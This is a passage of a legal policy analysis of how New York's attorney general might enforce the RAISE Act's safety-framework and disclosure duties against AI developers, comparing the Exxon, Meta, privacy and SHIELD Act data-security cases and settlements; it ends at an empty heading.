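"We tested this model for biological risk before release" is a statement of past fact. If the developer ran no such test, the statement is false, and the developer's internal records should show that. The developer could still escape liability if, for example, its testing team had mistakenly reported the test as complete and the person who wrote the statement had no reason to doubt the report.

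The case would be harder if the developer tested an early version of the model and then trained it further. The developer would argue that it had tested "this model". The attorney general would need evidence that the further training made a difference, such as a later test with a much higher score.

The statement could also mislead if the developer ran the test and the model showed dangerous capabilities. It would be literally true, but many readers would assume that the result was reassuring. If the developer had disclosed the result in its transparency report, though, it could argue, as Exxon did, that readers must consider everything the company published.

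"We aim to lead in safety" would be very difficult to challenge. "Aim" works like JBS's "ambition", and "lead" has no precise meaning. The statement may also fall outside the ban, because "safety" could refer to offensive language or children's accounts instead of catastrophic risk. For a plausible case, the attorney general would need strong evidence that the aim was a sham, such as a memo showing that managers had already decided to end all testing for catastrophic risks. Even then, the developer could point to whatever it still spent on safety, much as JBS pointed to its bond.

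A promise such as "we will test every new model for biological risk before release" falls between these two. On Borrok's reasoning, it is misleading if the company had no plan or intention to run the tests when it made the promise. If the company intended to run them but later gave up, the promise was probably not false when made. But if the promise is in the company's framework, skipping a test violates the RAISE Act whatever the company originally intended.

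### Whether the framework claim avoids Exxon's problems

A law requiring Exxon to follow its own published methods would have changed what the state had to prove. In 2014 Exxon wrote that all significant proposed projects had to include a cost of carbon. Under such a law, the state could have searched Exxon's internal models for projects without one. It would not have needed to show that an investor was misled or to estimate shareholders' losses, and it would have mattered much less that the costs were far in the future.

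The RAISE Act gives the attorney general this kind of claim against large developers. It is probably her best answer to the Exxon defeat, but it would not solve every problem in that case. Exxon had qualified its policy with "where appropriate", and Ostrager refused to rule that planners should have applied the company's default figures to every project. A developer that qualifies its testing commitments in the same way could expect a similar argument to work. Unlike JBS, it could not safely write the whole document as a list of ambitions, because the Act requires a detailed description of how the developer handles each risk.

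A framework claim would still depend on technical evidence. To prove that a company skipped or weakened a test, the state may have to establish which version of a model the staff tested, how many attempts they gave it and whether its safeguards were on. The people who know this best work for the developer. Exxon's employees all supported their company at trial, and the state's own expert could not fully explain the models he had altered. An expert who misunderstood a developer's tests could damage an AI case in the same way.

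The office investigated Exxon for about three years before suing. An investigation that long could use up the three-year time limit that probably applies to RAISE Act penalties, unless the developer agreed to extend it.

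## The lawsuits against Meta over competition and harm to children

New York has also joined two large coalitions of states against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The first sued over competition and lost because it had waited too long. The second sued over harm to children, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion.

| | Competition | Harm to children |
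|---|---|---|
| Main conduct at issue | Buying Instagram (2012) and WhatsApp (2014) | Product design, children's data and public statements about safety |
| Investigation began | 2019 | 2021 |
| States sued | December 2020 | October 2023 |
| First major ruling | Dismissal, June 2021 | Some claims narrowed, October 2024 |
| End | States lost their appeal, April 2023 | Settlement during trial, August 2026 |
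| Time from suit to end | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 10 months |

### The competition suit

On 9 December 2020, New York's attorney general and 47 others sued Facebook, as Meta was then called, in federal court in Washington, D.C. They alleged that it had protected a monopoly in social networking by buying potential rivals. It had paid $1 billion for Instagram and $19 billion for WhatsApp. They also objected to its policy of cutting off outside apps that competed with it, and they wanted the court to consider breaking the company up.

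Internal emails gave the states good evidence of motive. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had written in 2008 that "it is better to buy than compete", and in 2012 he discussed buying companies like Instagram to "neutralize a potential competitor". But the purchases had been front-page news, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reviewed the Instagram deal in 2012 without blocking it, so the states could hardly argue that they had only just found out about the deals.

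Judge James Boasberg dismissed the suit in June 2021, relying mainly on laches, a defense against plaintiffs who seek an injunction or similar order after an unreasonable delay that harmed the defendant. Laches has no fixed deadline, but courts use the four-year limit on federal antitrust suits for damages as a guide. The states had waited more than eight years after the Instagram deal and more than six after the WhatsApp deal. Facebook had spent those years investing in both businesses and combining them with its own, so separating them would cost far more than it would have at the start.

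On appeal, the states argued that laches should not bind governments that sue to protect the public. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in *New York v. Meta Platforms* (2023), because the statute they sued under lets states seek injunctions on the same terms as private plaintiffs. The court also rejected the claim about outside apps.

The FTC had filed a parallel case on the same day as the states. Laches does not normally apply to the federal government, so the FTC's case survived to a trial in 2025, but Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November that year. The FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, whatever its position in 2012. By 2025 TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users, and friends' posts took up only 17 percent of users' time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram. Although laches did not stop the FTC's case, the delay still hurt it, because the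 market the FTC had described in 2020 no longer existed. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

### What delay could do to a RAISE Act case

Laches is unlikely to defeat a RAISE Act suit. The Act provides for penalties, and suits for penalties have a fixed time limit, probably three years. Laches is also unlikely to defeat a suit for an injunction under Executive Law 63(12), because New York courts generally don't apply it against the state when it enforces a public right.

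The fixed limit is the greater danger, because it may start at the breach even if nobody outside the company knows about it. A developer that secretly skipped a test in 2027 could be safe from penalties by 2031. The attorney general can reduce this risk with a tolling agreement, in which a company under investigation agrees to pause the time limit. Companies sign these agreements partly because the office might otherwise sue at once. In the youth case, the states and Meta signed two, in 2021 and 2023.

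Later changes in the market would be a less serious problem for the attorney general than they were for the FTC. A RAISE Act claim concerns a past act, such as a false statement on the day of a model's release, and market changes cannot make that statement true. They could still make an injunction pointless if the developer had already withdrawn the model.

### The youth suit and Meta's internal research

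The second case began after the Wall Street Journal published stories in 2021 based on leaked internal research from Meta. A group of attorneys general then opened an investigation, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. James was among the 33 attorneys general who sued in federal court in October 2023, according to *AG James Joins Federal Lawsuit Against Meta*, from Finger Lakes Daily News. By 2026 the coalition had 29 states.

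The states alleged that Meta had designed features it knew were harmful to young users, misled the public about the harm, and collected data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal law requires. Meta denied this and asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that request on 29 June 2026, and its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out much of the evidence.

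In a 2018 statement to the BBC, Meta denied ever designing its products to be addictive. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress he did not believe the research suggested its products were addictive. But a 2019 company presentation on teenagers' well-being described addiction as common on Instagram. One employee wrote that "some of our users are addicted to our products" and worried about incentives to make them more so. Another internal document suggested that tools for limiting time on the apps were useful as "proof points" but did little to change behavior.

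Meta replied that its denials could not be false because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could give the word "addiction" its ordinary meaning. If the states proved that Meta had designed its apps to cause compulsive use, the denials would be misleading on their face, and the states would not need consumer surveys. The states in the Exxon and JBS cases had no such direct contradiction to rely on.

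Meta also argued that its researchers' beliefs did not necessarily reflect what its executives knew. This matters in the 13 states, not including New York, whose laws Meta says require some kind of knowledge. The judge still found enough evidence of personal knowledge, because Zuckerberg and Mosseri had received a 2019 email about problematic use and Zuckerberg had testified that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

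This part of the ruling is relevant to the RAISE Act's good-faith exception. If an AI executive said publicly that a model could not help anyone build a bioweapon, but the testing team had emailed her a report that it could, she would struggle to show that her statement was honest and reasonable. She would have a better defense if the team had not shared the report with anyone else, although the attorney general could ask why nobody had checked with the team.

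The states made mistakes too. They had collected more than 100 statements they considered deceptive, but by the April 2026 hearing, two and a half years after they sued, neither side had given the judge a list of the ones at issue. She ordered the states to identify them before trial. A RAISE Act claim about one sentence in a transparency report would be easier to manage.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

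Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers held that the law limited the states' unfair design claims to those about filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's multiple accounts. The states could also continue with their deception claims, because those concerned Meta's own statements.

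In the week before the trial began, a court dismissed Meta's appeal over Section 230 and refused to halt the trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026).

Section 230 should be a weak defense to a RAISE Act suit, because the attorney general would be suing over the developer's own framework and safety statements. A developer could raise the defense in a case about a chatbot's harmful answers, but it would have to persuade a court that someone else had provided those answers.

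Meta argued that the First Amendment protected four statements of opinion from 2021, including Mosseri's. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the judge left a jury to decide whether Meta had been joining a public debate or reassuring customers. She also rejected Meta's claim that it was immune from liability for what it had told Congress and other official bodies. People who petition the government have some protection, but the states had evidence that Meta planned to spread the same messages to the public. AI executives often testify about safety, and they could face the same problem if their companies reuse the testimony in publicity.

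A developer might have a stronger First Amendment argument against the duty to publish a framework at all. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that the amount of risk it considers acceptable is also an opinion. New York would answer that a framework describes how a company tests and protects its own product, which makes it more like a safety label. That answer seems more convincing for test results than for risk thresholds.

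### The trial and the settlement

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. It covered only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey and was a bellwether, a test case that helps the other plaintiffs judge their chances (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Mosseri had begun testifying, and Zuckerberg was due to follow, when the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August.

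In March a New Mexico jury took only a day to find that Meta had misled consumers about child safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta said it would appeal.

The states will receive at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections, according to Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026). New York's guaranteed share is about $79 million a year and a one-time payment of $30 million, or roughly $820 million in total, based on figures in Fox 5 NY's *Meta's landmark $18 billion settlement* (2026). James (2026) put the state's maximum, including the conditional money, at $1.15 billion.

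For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the guaranteed payments come to about two days' sales a year. Even the full $17.1 billion is only about 1.2 percent of its market value, as Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, points out. The changes to its products may cost it more. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones:

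- Users under 18 have a default limit of two hours a day and cannot use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees.
- Meta stops showing them the number of likes and lets them choose a feed that is not personalized.
- An independent auditor has broad access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.
- A court order prohibits Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

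Some of these terms go beyond what the states could have won at trial on their design claims, because like counts and personalized feeds were not among the three kinds of feature the judge had left in the case. The settlement is therefore little guide to how far Section 230 reaches, but it shows that a company facing a jury may give up something the law protects.

The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This sensibly answers a company's complaint that a settlement will send its customers to competitors. The attorney general could offer an AI developer the same kind of bargain, requiring stricter testing once its rivals agree to it.

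Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the day it was announced, after raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judgment gave Meta six months to change its products. In December 2026, more than two months of that period remained.

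### How far the comparison goes

An AI developer might conclude from the Meta case that any safety research it keeps on file could be used against it in court. It could do less research, or route the most sensitive work through lawyers and claim privilege. The RAISE Act makes both tactics riskier for large developers, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and one that stopped testing would have to publicly change its framework or violate it. A developer could still choose not to study the most awkward questions.

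The attorney general would have much less bargaining power under the RAISE Act than the states had against Meta. The states threatened Meta with penalties and the loss of profits under many states' laws at once, on behalf of children who had already used its apps for years. Under section 1427, New York would seek a few million dollars, perhaps over a risk that had not yet hurt anyone. A developer facing only that claim would have little reason to accept an outside auditor, but it might if the attorney general added fraud claims under the general laws or if other states joined her.

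She would, however, have less to prove in a claim that a developer broke its own framework. Such a claim would not involve the questions the states had to argue against Meta: what "addictive" means, whether Meta's apps cause compulsive use and whether its statements were connected to trade.

A narrower case should also be quicker, but it could still end too late to affect the model that prompted it. Almost five years passed between the first newspaper stories about Meta's research and the settlement, and Instagram was still recognizably the same product at the end. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If a RAISE Act case took only a year and a half, the developer would probably have released several newer models before the judgment, and the penalty could only influence how it tested the next one.

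## Settlements over false security and privacy claims

A settlement can come much faster than the Meta judgment did. The video-calling company Zoom reached an agreement with the attorney general's office on 7 May 2020, within weeks of press reports that its encryption was weaker than it had claimed. The office has settled similar disputes with technology companies for about a decade. These settlements are the closest parallels to a RAISE Act case over a false safety claim, because they concern products that did not work as the companies had described.

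### Claims and contrary facts

For years a Google help page told users that with Location History off, "the places you go are no longer stored". Turning it off did stop that setting from recording, but a second setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and also saved some location data. The *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* that 40 state attorneys general reached with Google in 2022 lists several other ways Google could track a user, including Wi-Fi scans and IP addresses.

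The dating app Jack'd told users that nobody else could see their private pictures until they unlocked them. According to the security company Sophos, anyone with a web browser who knew where to look could see the pictures without logging in, and the app's owner left them exposed for a year despite knowing about the flaw. The owner paid $240,000 in 2019.

Saturn Technologies promised high school students that only verified students from their own school could join their community on its calendar and messaging app. This was true at first, when Saturn verified students through their school email accounts. In 2021 it made the check optional and disabled it for more than 4,000 schools, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. By August 2023 fewer than 30 percent of accounts had a verified email address, according to Kelley Drye, another law firm. Hunton, also a law firm, reports that Saturn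 made its promises at various times up to that month. An AI developer could make the same mistake by changing a model's safeguards and leaving the old system card online.

The office also objected to Saturn's replacement checks, one of which accepted a new user as a student if a single existing user had accepted them as a friend. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the office faulted Saturn for introducing such methods without evidence that they worked. On this theory, a company can mislead people by claiming more than it has tested, even if nobody proves that the product failed.

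In 2017, the office had taken a similar view of Cardiio, an app that measured heart rate with a phone's camera. The developer marketed the app for use after vigorous exercise but had never tested it on people after such exercise, according to a press release on PogoWasRight, a privacy news site. Cardiio and two other health app developers paid a combined $30,000 and agreed to give more information about how they had tested their apps, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2017). An AI developer would be in a similar position if it tested a safeguard only on simple requests but claimed that it could stop determined attackers.

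Google and its subsidiary YouTube settled with the FTC and New York in 2019 over allegations that YouTube had collected children's personal information without parental consent, in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The case did not depend on a false statement, but YouTube's sales pitch was useful evidence. YouTube had described itself to advertisers as the "#1 website regularly visited by kids", according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2019). But the FTC's chair complained that the company would not acknowledge that parts of its platform were clearly directed at children, as ETCentric's *Google Will Pay $170 Million in Record COPPA Settlement* reports.

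An AI developer might similarly tell drug companies that its model does expert-level biology while rating the model's biological risk as low in its system card. Both statements could be true, since designing a drug is different from making a weapon. But the sales pitch would give the attorney general a good reason to ask for the test results.

The Uber and Zoom agreements are weaker evidence about false claims than their publicity suggests. The New York Attorney General's office began investigating Uber in November 2014 amid reports that its executives could see riders' locations through a tool known internally as "God View", according to Orrick's *New York AG Requires Transportation Company to Enhance Data Security Practices* (2016). But the assurance that the office and Uber signed in January 2016 lists only one violation, late notice of a data breach, and contains no finding that Uber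 misled riders about who could see their locations.

Zoom claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, which should prevent anyone outside a call, including Zoom, from listening in. The New York Attorney General's *Letter Agreement between Zoom and the NYAG* (2020) cites press reports that the claim was false but contains no finding that Zoom broke the law. Both agreements show more about what gets the office's attention than about what it considers deceptive.

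### The terms

| Company | What prompted the case | Legal basis | Payment | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (2016) | Press reports | Breach notification law | $20,000 | Proof of compliance on request, at most once a year |
| Google and YouTube (2019) | Partly a New York investigation | COPPA | $170 million, including $34 million for New York | A system for channel owners to label children's content |
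| Zoom (2020) | Press reports | General fraud and deception laws, with no violation found | None | Yearly report by an outside auditor |
| Google, location data (2022) | A news story | General fraud and deception laws | $391.5 million, including over $20 million for New York | Yearly compliance reports and copies of an outside assessor's reports |
| Saturn (2025) | A watchdog's review and a parent's post | General fraud and deception laws | $650,000, of which $450,000 is suspended | Yearly certification for five years |

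A company's size explains little about how much it paid. Uber was heading for a valuation of $40 billion in late 2014, soon after the investigation began, according to *Uber To Settle With N.Y. Attorney General Over ‘God View’ Privacy Breach* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). It later agreed to pay $20,000, one two-millionth of that valuation. Zoom was hosting 200 million meeting participants a day and paid nothing, apparently because it had cooperated, fixed problems quickly and given schools free service during the pandemic. Saturn was much smaller, but it will owe the suspended $450,000 if it misreported its finances or materially breaches the agreement within ten years.

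The number of governments involved is a better guide to the size of a settlement. In these cases and the newer ones, New York never obtained more than $1 million for a false security or privacy claim when it acted alone. In November 2025 Illuminate Education, a school software company, agreed to pay three states $5.1 million after a data breach. New York expected $1.7 million of that, according to Long Island Life & Politics' *Educational Software Co. to Pay State $1.7M*. The states also found that the company's privacy policy had misrepresented its security, the cybersecurity news site teiss reports. Meta's settlement with 29 states is the largest the New York office has reached with a single company, according to Fortune (2026).

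Even large joint settlements can be small relative to a company's revenue. Google's $391.5 million settlement over location data cost about half a day's revenue for its parent, Alphabet, which took in about $283 billion in 2022.

New York can obtain larger settlements on its own when people have lost a measurable amount of money. Gibson Dunn lists a $16.75 million settlement in 2025 with a food-delivery platform over its tipping practices. A false claim about an AI model's safety might cause users no measurable financial loss, which would make the case more like Saturn's. The RAISE Act partly solves this problem for the attorney general because its penalties do not depend on financial loss. Even the $1 million maximum for a first violation is more than New York obtained on its own in any of the false-claim cases here.

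### Security programs, assessors and reports

Zoom's agreement has the most detailed security duties of the five. Its head of security must report to the chief executive every quarter and to the board twice a year. The company must also pay outsiders who find security flaws, and each year hire or assign testers to attack its systems using inside knowledge of how they work. It must send the office its annual SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the company's security controls. However, many terms require Zoom only to "continue" what it was already doing. The office seems to have accepted weaker terms in exchange for quick repairs. It kept some leverage because it could void the agreement at its own discretion in certain circumstances (Mondaq, 2020).

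Google had to explain its location tracking on a dedicated web page and delete location data in Web & App Activity within 30 days. It also had to share reports from an outside assessor it already employed under a 2011 FTC order, so the states got an expert check without setting up a new one. But Google sends these reports to Nebraska's attorney general, so other states may have to request them to check Google's compliance. States could use the same arrangement in a joint case against an AI developer, and New York would want to be the state that receives the reports.

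Saturn's agreement includes two unusual terms. The office must approve the app's user interface, and Saturn may not make claims about safety or user verification without a reasonable basis in "competent and reliable scientific evidence". An AI developer that accepted the second term would need such evidence before describing a model as safe.

The RAISE Act has no such rule, although a developer without evidence would struggle to show that a false statement was reasonable. It is harder to say what evidence would be good enough. A phone app either verifies school email addresses or it doesn't, but results from AI safety tests can change with the wording of the questions, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers, so two competent experts might disagree about whether a developer had tested enough.

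### Who finds the problem

Outsiders noticed the problem first in six of eight matters: Uber, Zoom, Google's location tracking, Saturn, Jack'd and the health apps. Reporters exposed several of these problems. A 2018 Associated Press story led the states to investigate Google, according to a press release in Long Island Business, *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $391.5 Million from Google*. The office learned of the health apps from consumer complaints and reports to its Health Care Bureau, as Ad Law Access' *NY AG Enters Mobile Health App Enforcement Arena* (2017) explains. The YouTube case, by contrast, resulted partly from New York's own investigation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Google and YouTube Pay Record $170 Million Fine* (2019).

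In the eighth matter, the office also found false claims by testing products. In 2018 it examined dozens of mobile apps that handled sensitive information and settled with five companies, including Western Union, Priceline and Equifax's consumer business. All five had promised users reasonable security, but their apps did not properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity, so someone on the same coffee shop Wi-Fi could have impersonated the company's server and collected passwords or credit card numbers. The office's announcement, *NYS A.G. Underwood Announces Settlements With Five Companies* (reprinted by the blogger Dissent, 2018), describes an effort to find such flaws before thieves did. It mentions new security programs but no payments.

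The office could test some AI safety claims in the same way. If a developer announced that its chatbot refused to help with cyberattacks, investigators could ask it for help in hundreds of ways. The 2018 tests needed only free software and had a clear right answer, but judging whether a chatbot's response would help someone make a biological weapon requires a specialist. Investigators also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

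Outsiders would have similar trouble checking claims about internal testing. Security researchers can often show that a public safeguard fails, as one did with Jack'd, but they cannot see whether a developer skipped an internal test or changed its results. For claims about testing, the attorney general would have to rely on employees, outside evaluators with access to the company, or documents she subpoenas. Past press discoveries therefore suggest better prospects for cases about safeguards than for cases about testing.

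### Untested findings and unannounced cases

No court tested the facts in these agreements at trial. Google did not admit the states' findings, and Uber and Zoom neither admitted nor denied the office's account. Meta, which settled during a trial, has not admitted wrongdoing either, according to News From The States.

A company's silence after a settlement is not good evidence that it agrees with the findings. Uber, for example, promised not to deny publicly that its assurance had a factual basis, although it could still defend itself in proceedings that did not involve the office. Some of the findings also depend on what Uber told investigators, such as its statement that it had removed riders' personal information from the "God View" tool. The office could cancel the agreement if a material statement proved false, but the assurance does not mention an independent check of this one.

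The office also chooses which cases to announce. All eight matters ended in a settlement, so they do not show how often the office investigated a company and found its claims to be true, or how many false claims it ignored. Many of the announced cases involve children, private photos or people's movements, which voters easily understand. A misleading description of a bioweapons test may be more dangerous but harder to explain, and the settlements reveal little about how the office would rank it against a simpler privacy case.

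### A typical sentence from a safety framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deployed a model with "High" capability. OpenAI defines the "High" level for dangerous abilities such as helping to create biological weapons.

This sentence is a rule for future releases, so a single bad release would break the rule without making the sentence false. A false statement is more likely when the company applies the rule to a particular model. Suppose its system card announces that a new model has High capability in biology and that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. To call that false, the attorney general would need evidence that the safeguards fell short when the company made the claim. The settlements suggest where she might look:

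- The safeguard protected one route to the model and left another open, as with Google's location settings. A filter might run in the company's chatbot but not in the version it sells to programmers.
- The company had weakened or switched off the safeguard and kept the old claim, as Saturn did with its email checks.
- The company had tested the safeguard only in easier conditions than the claim covered, as Cardiio did with its heart rate app.
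- The company knew of a way around the safeguard but neither fixed it nor corrected the claim, like the owner of Jack'd.

Even with such evidence, the word "sufficiently" would be open to interpretation. If the safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests, the company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the RAISE Act sets no minimum percentage. Her best evidence would be the company's own standard. If its staff had set a target of 99 percent before the release, or had written that 95 percent was too low, the system card would contradict the company's internal judgment. Without such a record, the case could become a dispute between experts about how much risk is tolerable.

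## Settlements over weak data security under the SHIELD Act

The attorney general already enforces a duty that rests on a word as open to interpretation as "sufficiently". The SHIELD Act has required businesses to protect New Yorkers' private information with "reasonable" safeguards since 21 March 2020, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A company can break this rule without making a false claim about its security. The office's settlements under the act are therefore its closest experience to judging whether an AI developer's precautions were good enough.

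### What the statute requires

The duty is in section 899-bb of the General Business Law. It applies to any business that owns or licenses computerized data containing a New York resident's private information, such as a Social Security number. New York State Senate's *Section 899-BB*, the official text, treats a business as compliant if it has a security program with reasonable safeguards of three kinds:

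- **Administrative:** for example, putting an employee in charge of security, identifying foreseeable risks, training staff, and choosing service providers that can protect the data and binding them by contract.
- **Technical:** for example, assessing risks in network and software design, detecting and responding to attacks, and regularly testing key controls.
- **Physical:** for example, preventing intrusions and erasing data within a reasonable time after the business stops needing it.

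The text does not mention passwords, encryption or multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A business could do everything on the list and still argue with the office about whether it had done enough.

A business also counts as compliant if it is subject to another data security regime and complies with it. The statute names the federal rules for financial firms and for health data (HIPAA), as well as DFS's cybersecurity regulation. This spares a hospital from meeting two conflicting standards. A hospital that doesn't comply with HIPAA can't rely on this provision, and medical providers have signed many of the office's recent settlements.

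The SHIELD Act sets a lighter duty for small businesses, whose safeguards must be appropriate for their size and complexity, their activities and the sensitivity of the data. A business is small if it has fewer than 50 employees, less than $3 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or less than $5 million in assets. The RAISE Act is also more lenient toward smaller companies, but it removes penalties entirely instead of adjusting the standard.

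A violation of section 899-bb counts as a violation of section 349, so the attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $5,000 per violation. In March 2025 she sued Allstate and its National General unit over breaches that exposed the driver's license numbers of more than 165,000 New Yorkers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Sues Allstate Over Driver's License Number Breaches* (2025). If a court counted each person as one violation, the maximum penalty would be more than $825 million. No settlement has come close to that amount, but the risk gives companies a strong reason to negotiate. AI developers have much less to fear from the RAISE Act, which caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

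### How one breach gives "reasonable" a meaning

The law firm Warshaw Burstein notes in *Data Breach Liability in New York* that the SHIELD Act does not precisely define "reasonable". Most of the detail comes from what the Attorney General's office has criticized after breaches.

Two groups of hackers broke into the network of Albany ENT & Allergy Services, a medical practice, between 23 March and 4 April 2023. After the first attack, an IT vendor restored the systems without finding out how the hackers got in, and the second group attacked days later. The practice could not trace the first intrusion because it had not kept its server logs long enough. Forensic investigators later concluded that the hackers had probably used an unpatched flaw in a firewall.

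The HIPAA Journal's *Albany ENT & Allergy Services Pays $500K Penalty* reports that the attorney general's office found the practice had encrypted its laptops but not other systems that held patient data, and that some of its devices still stored unencrypted data months after the attacks. The office also found that the practice used multi-factor login for only some remote access. It had outsourced its IT to two vendors, which New York law allows, but the one employee who supervised them had no training or experience in IT or security.

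These findings are much more specific than the statute. The statute calls for businesses to choose capable service providers and bind them by contract, but the office also expected someone competent to check the vendors' work afterwards. It treated a control that covered only part of the network as a failing. It also examined the whole security program, not just the firewall flaw that probably let the hackers in. An AI developer that reports one incident should likewise expect questions about every part of its framework.

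Published summaries disagree about what the practice paid. National Law Review puts the civil penalties at $2.75 million, while The HIPAA Journal reports a $500,000 penalty and a $2.25 million investment in security. According to a report reposted by the security site CISO2CISO, the penalty was $1 million, with half of it suspended if the practice spends at least $450,000 a year on security for five years. These terms reconcile the two accounts, since the security spending comes to $2.25 million and the remaining $500,000 of the penalty brings the total to $2.75 million. *NY Health Provider To Boost Data Security To End AG's Probe* (Grande, 2024) also describes the total as penalties and security improvements combined.

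### The controls that recur

The table compares Albany ENT's settlement with seven others. The failings are the states' allegations or findings, which no court tested.

| Company | Main failings | Main fixes | People affected | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeMed (2022) | No multi-factor login for an email account, weak passwords, few logs | Security program, encryption, penetration tests, stronger logins | 98,632 New Yorkers | $600,000 |
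| GEICO (2024) | Quoting tools that exposed license numbers | Data inventory, stronger logins, monitoring | 116,000 New Yorkers | $9.75 million, jointly with DFS |
| Travelers (2024) | No multi-factor login for agents, license numbers in plain text | Same as GEICO | About 4,000 New Yorkers | $1.55 million, jointly with DFS |
| Albany ENT (2024) | Missing patches, short-lived logs, patchy encryption, poor vendor oversight | Security program, outside assessments, vendor oversight | Over 213,000 New Yorkers | $500,000, plus $500,000 suspended |
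| OrthopedicsNY (2025) | No multi-factor login or encryption | Yearly risk assessments, encryption, monitoring | Over 650,000 people | $500,000 |
| 23andMe (2026) | No basic protections to prevent or detect the breach | Risk assessments, a data security board | Over 305,000 New Yorkers | $18 million, including over $705,000 for New York |
| Boston Children's Health Physicians and XTIUM (2026) | Unfixed audit findings, an unencrypted archive, poor vendor oversight | Stronger data security | About 825,000 New Yorkers | $2.7 million, including $2.1 million for New York |
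| Perry Johnson (2026) | No multi-factor login, unencrypted files, alerts that reached nobody | Multi-factor login, encryption, yearly risk assessments | 4.2 million New Yorkers | $300,000 to four states, plus $9.7 million suspended |

Multi-factor login is the most common missing control. At Travelers, hackers used stolen passwords to enter a portal for insurance agents and generate reports full of license numbers. The company learned of the breach seven months later from an outside data provider, according to SecurityWeek. WGY's *OrthoNY to Pay $500K After Data Breach Exposes Personal Info* (2025) reports that hackers also used stolen passwords to get into OrthopedicsNY. A company that relies on passwords alone for remote access would now find it very hard to convince the office that its security is reasonable.

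Encryption limits the damage once an intruder is inside a network. *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* (Ledda, 2026) reports that executives at Boston Children's Health Physicians, a pediatric network, knew for at least two years that an archive of more than a million billing records was unencrypted. The network had also learned from a 2023 audit that it had no incident response plan and no program for assessing its security vendor. When the attorney general announced the settlement, she stressed that the network had known about its weaknesses and had not fixed them.

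Perry Johnson, a medical transcription company, had software that recorded an intruder's movements but did not alert the security team. The theft went on for two months, until the hackers told the company about it (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*).

The office holds both vendors and their clients responsible. XTIUM, which provided network security for the pediatric network, signed the same settlement. Hackers had reached 18 of its clients' networks, and XTIUM still could not determine how the breach had started. An AI developer that hires an outside company to secure its models could still be held responsible for a breach.

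In January 2022 the office also published a guide to credential stuffing, in which hackers try passwords stolen from one website on another, after finding more than 1.1 million customer accounts compromised this way. A broader guide to data security followed in April 2023, with advice on subjects including secure logins, encryption and service providers. The guides aren't binding, but they make it harder for a company to claim surprise. Hackers used credential stuffing against the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2023, and the company blamed customers for how they had used passwords and set up their accounts, according to a statement by James's office quoted in The Record. The office had already told businesses to plan for reused passwords, which made this a weak excuse.

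### How far the settlements define the law

Each settlement lists several failings together, so a company with multi-factor login but no encryption cannot tell from the settlements whether it is breaking the law. They also do not show what security the office would accept as sufficient, because nearly all of them began with a breach. A clinic with the same weaknesses as OrthopedicsNY but no breach would probably never have come to the office's attention.

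The Allstate case could test the office's reading in court, but the parties spent much of the first year arguing about which court should hear it. Allstate moved the case to federal court because the state's claims raised questions of federal law, including whether a company that complies with federal data security rules is safe from liability under state law. Judge Lewis Kaplan sent the case back on 28 October 2025 (Maatman, Garippo and Underwood, 2025, *New York State (Court) Of Mind*). He thought the answer to the compliance question would depend so heavily on the facts that it would offer little guidance for later cases. A ruling on what is "reasonable" could have the same limitation.

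The office can still spread its interpretation of the law across an industry by repeating it in settlements. The GEICO and Travelers breaches were part of a wider hacking campaign against insurers' online quoting systems, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024). In October 2025, the office and DFS settled with eight more auto insurers over similar failings for more than $19 million in total, as Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025) reports. This approach will work less well for frontier AI, which has far fewer companies and so will produce fewer settlements to compare.

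### What determines the payment

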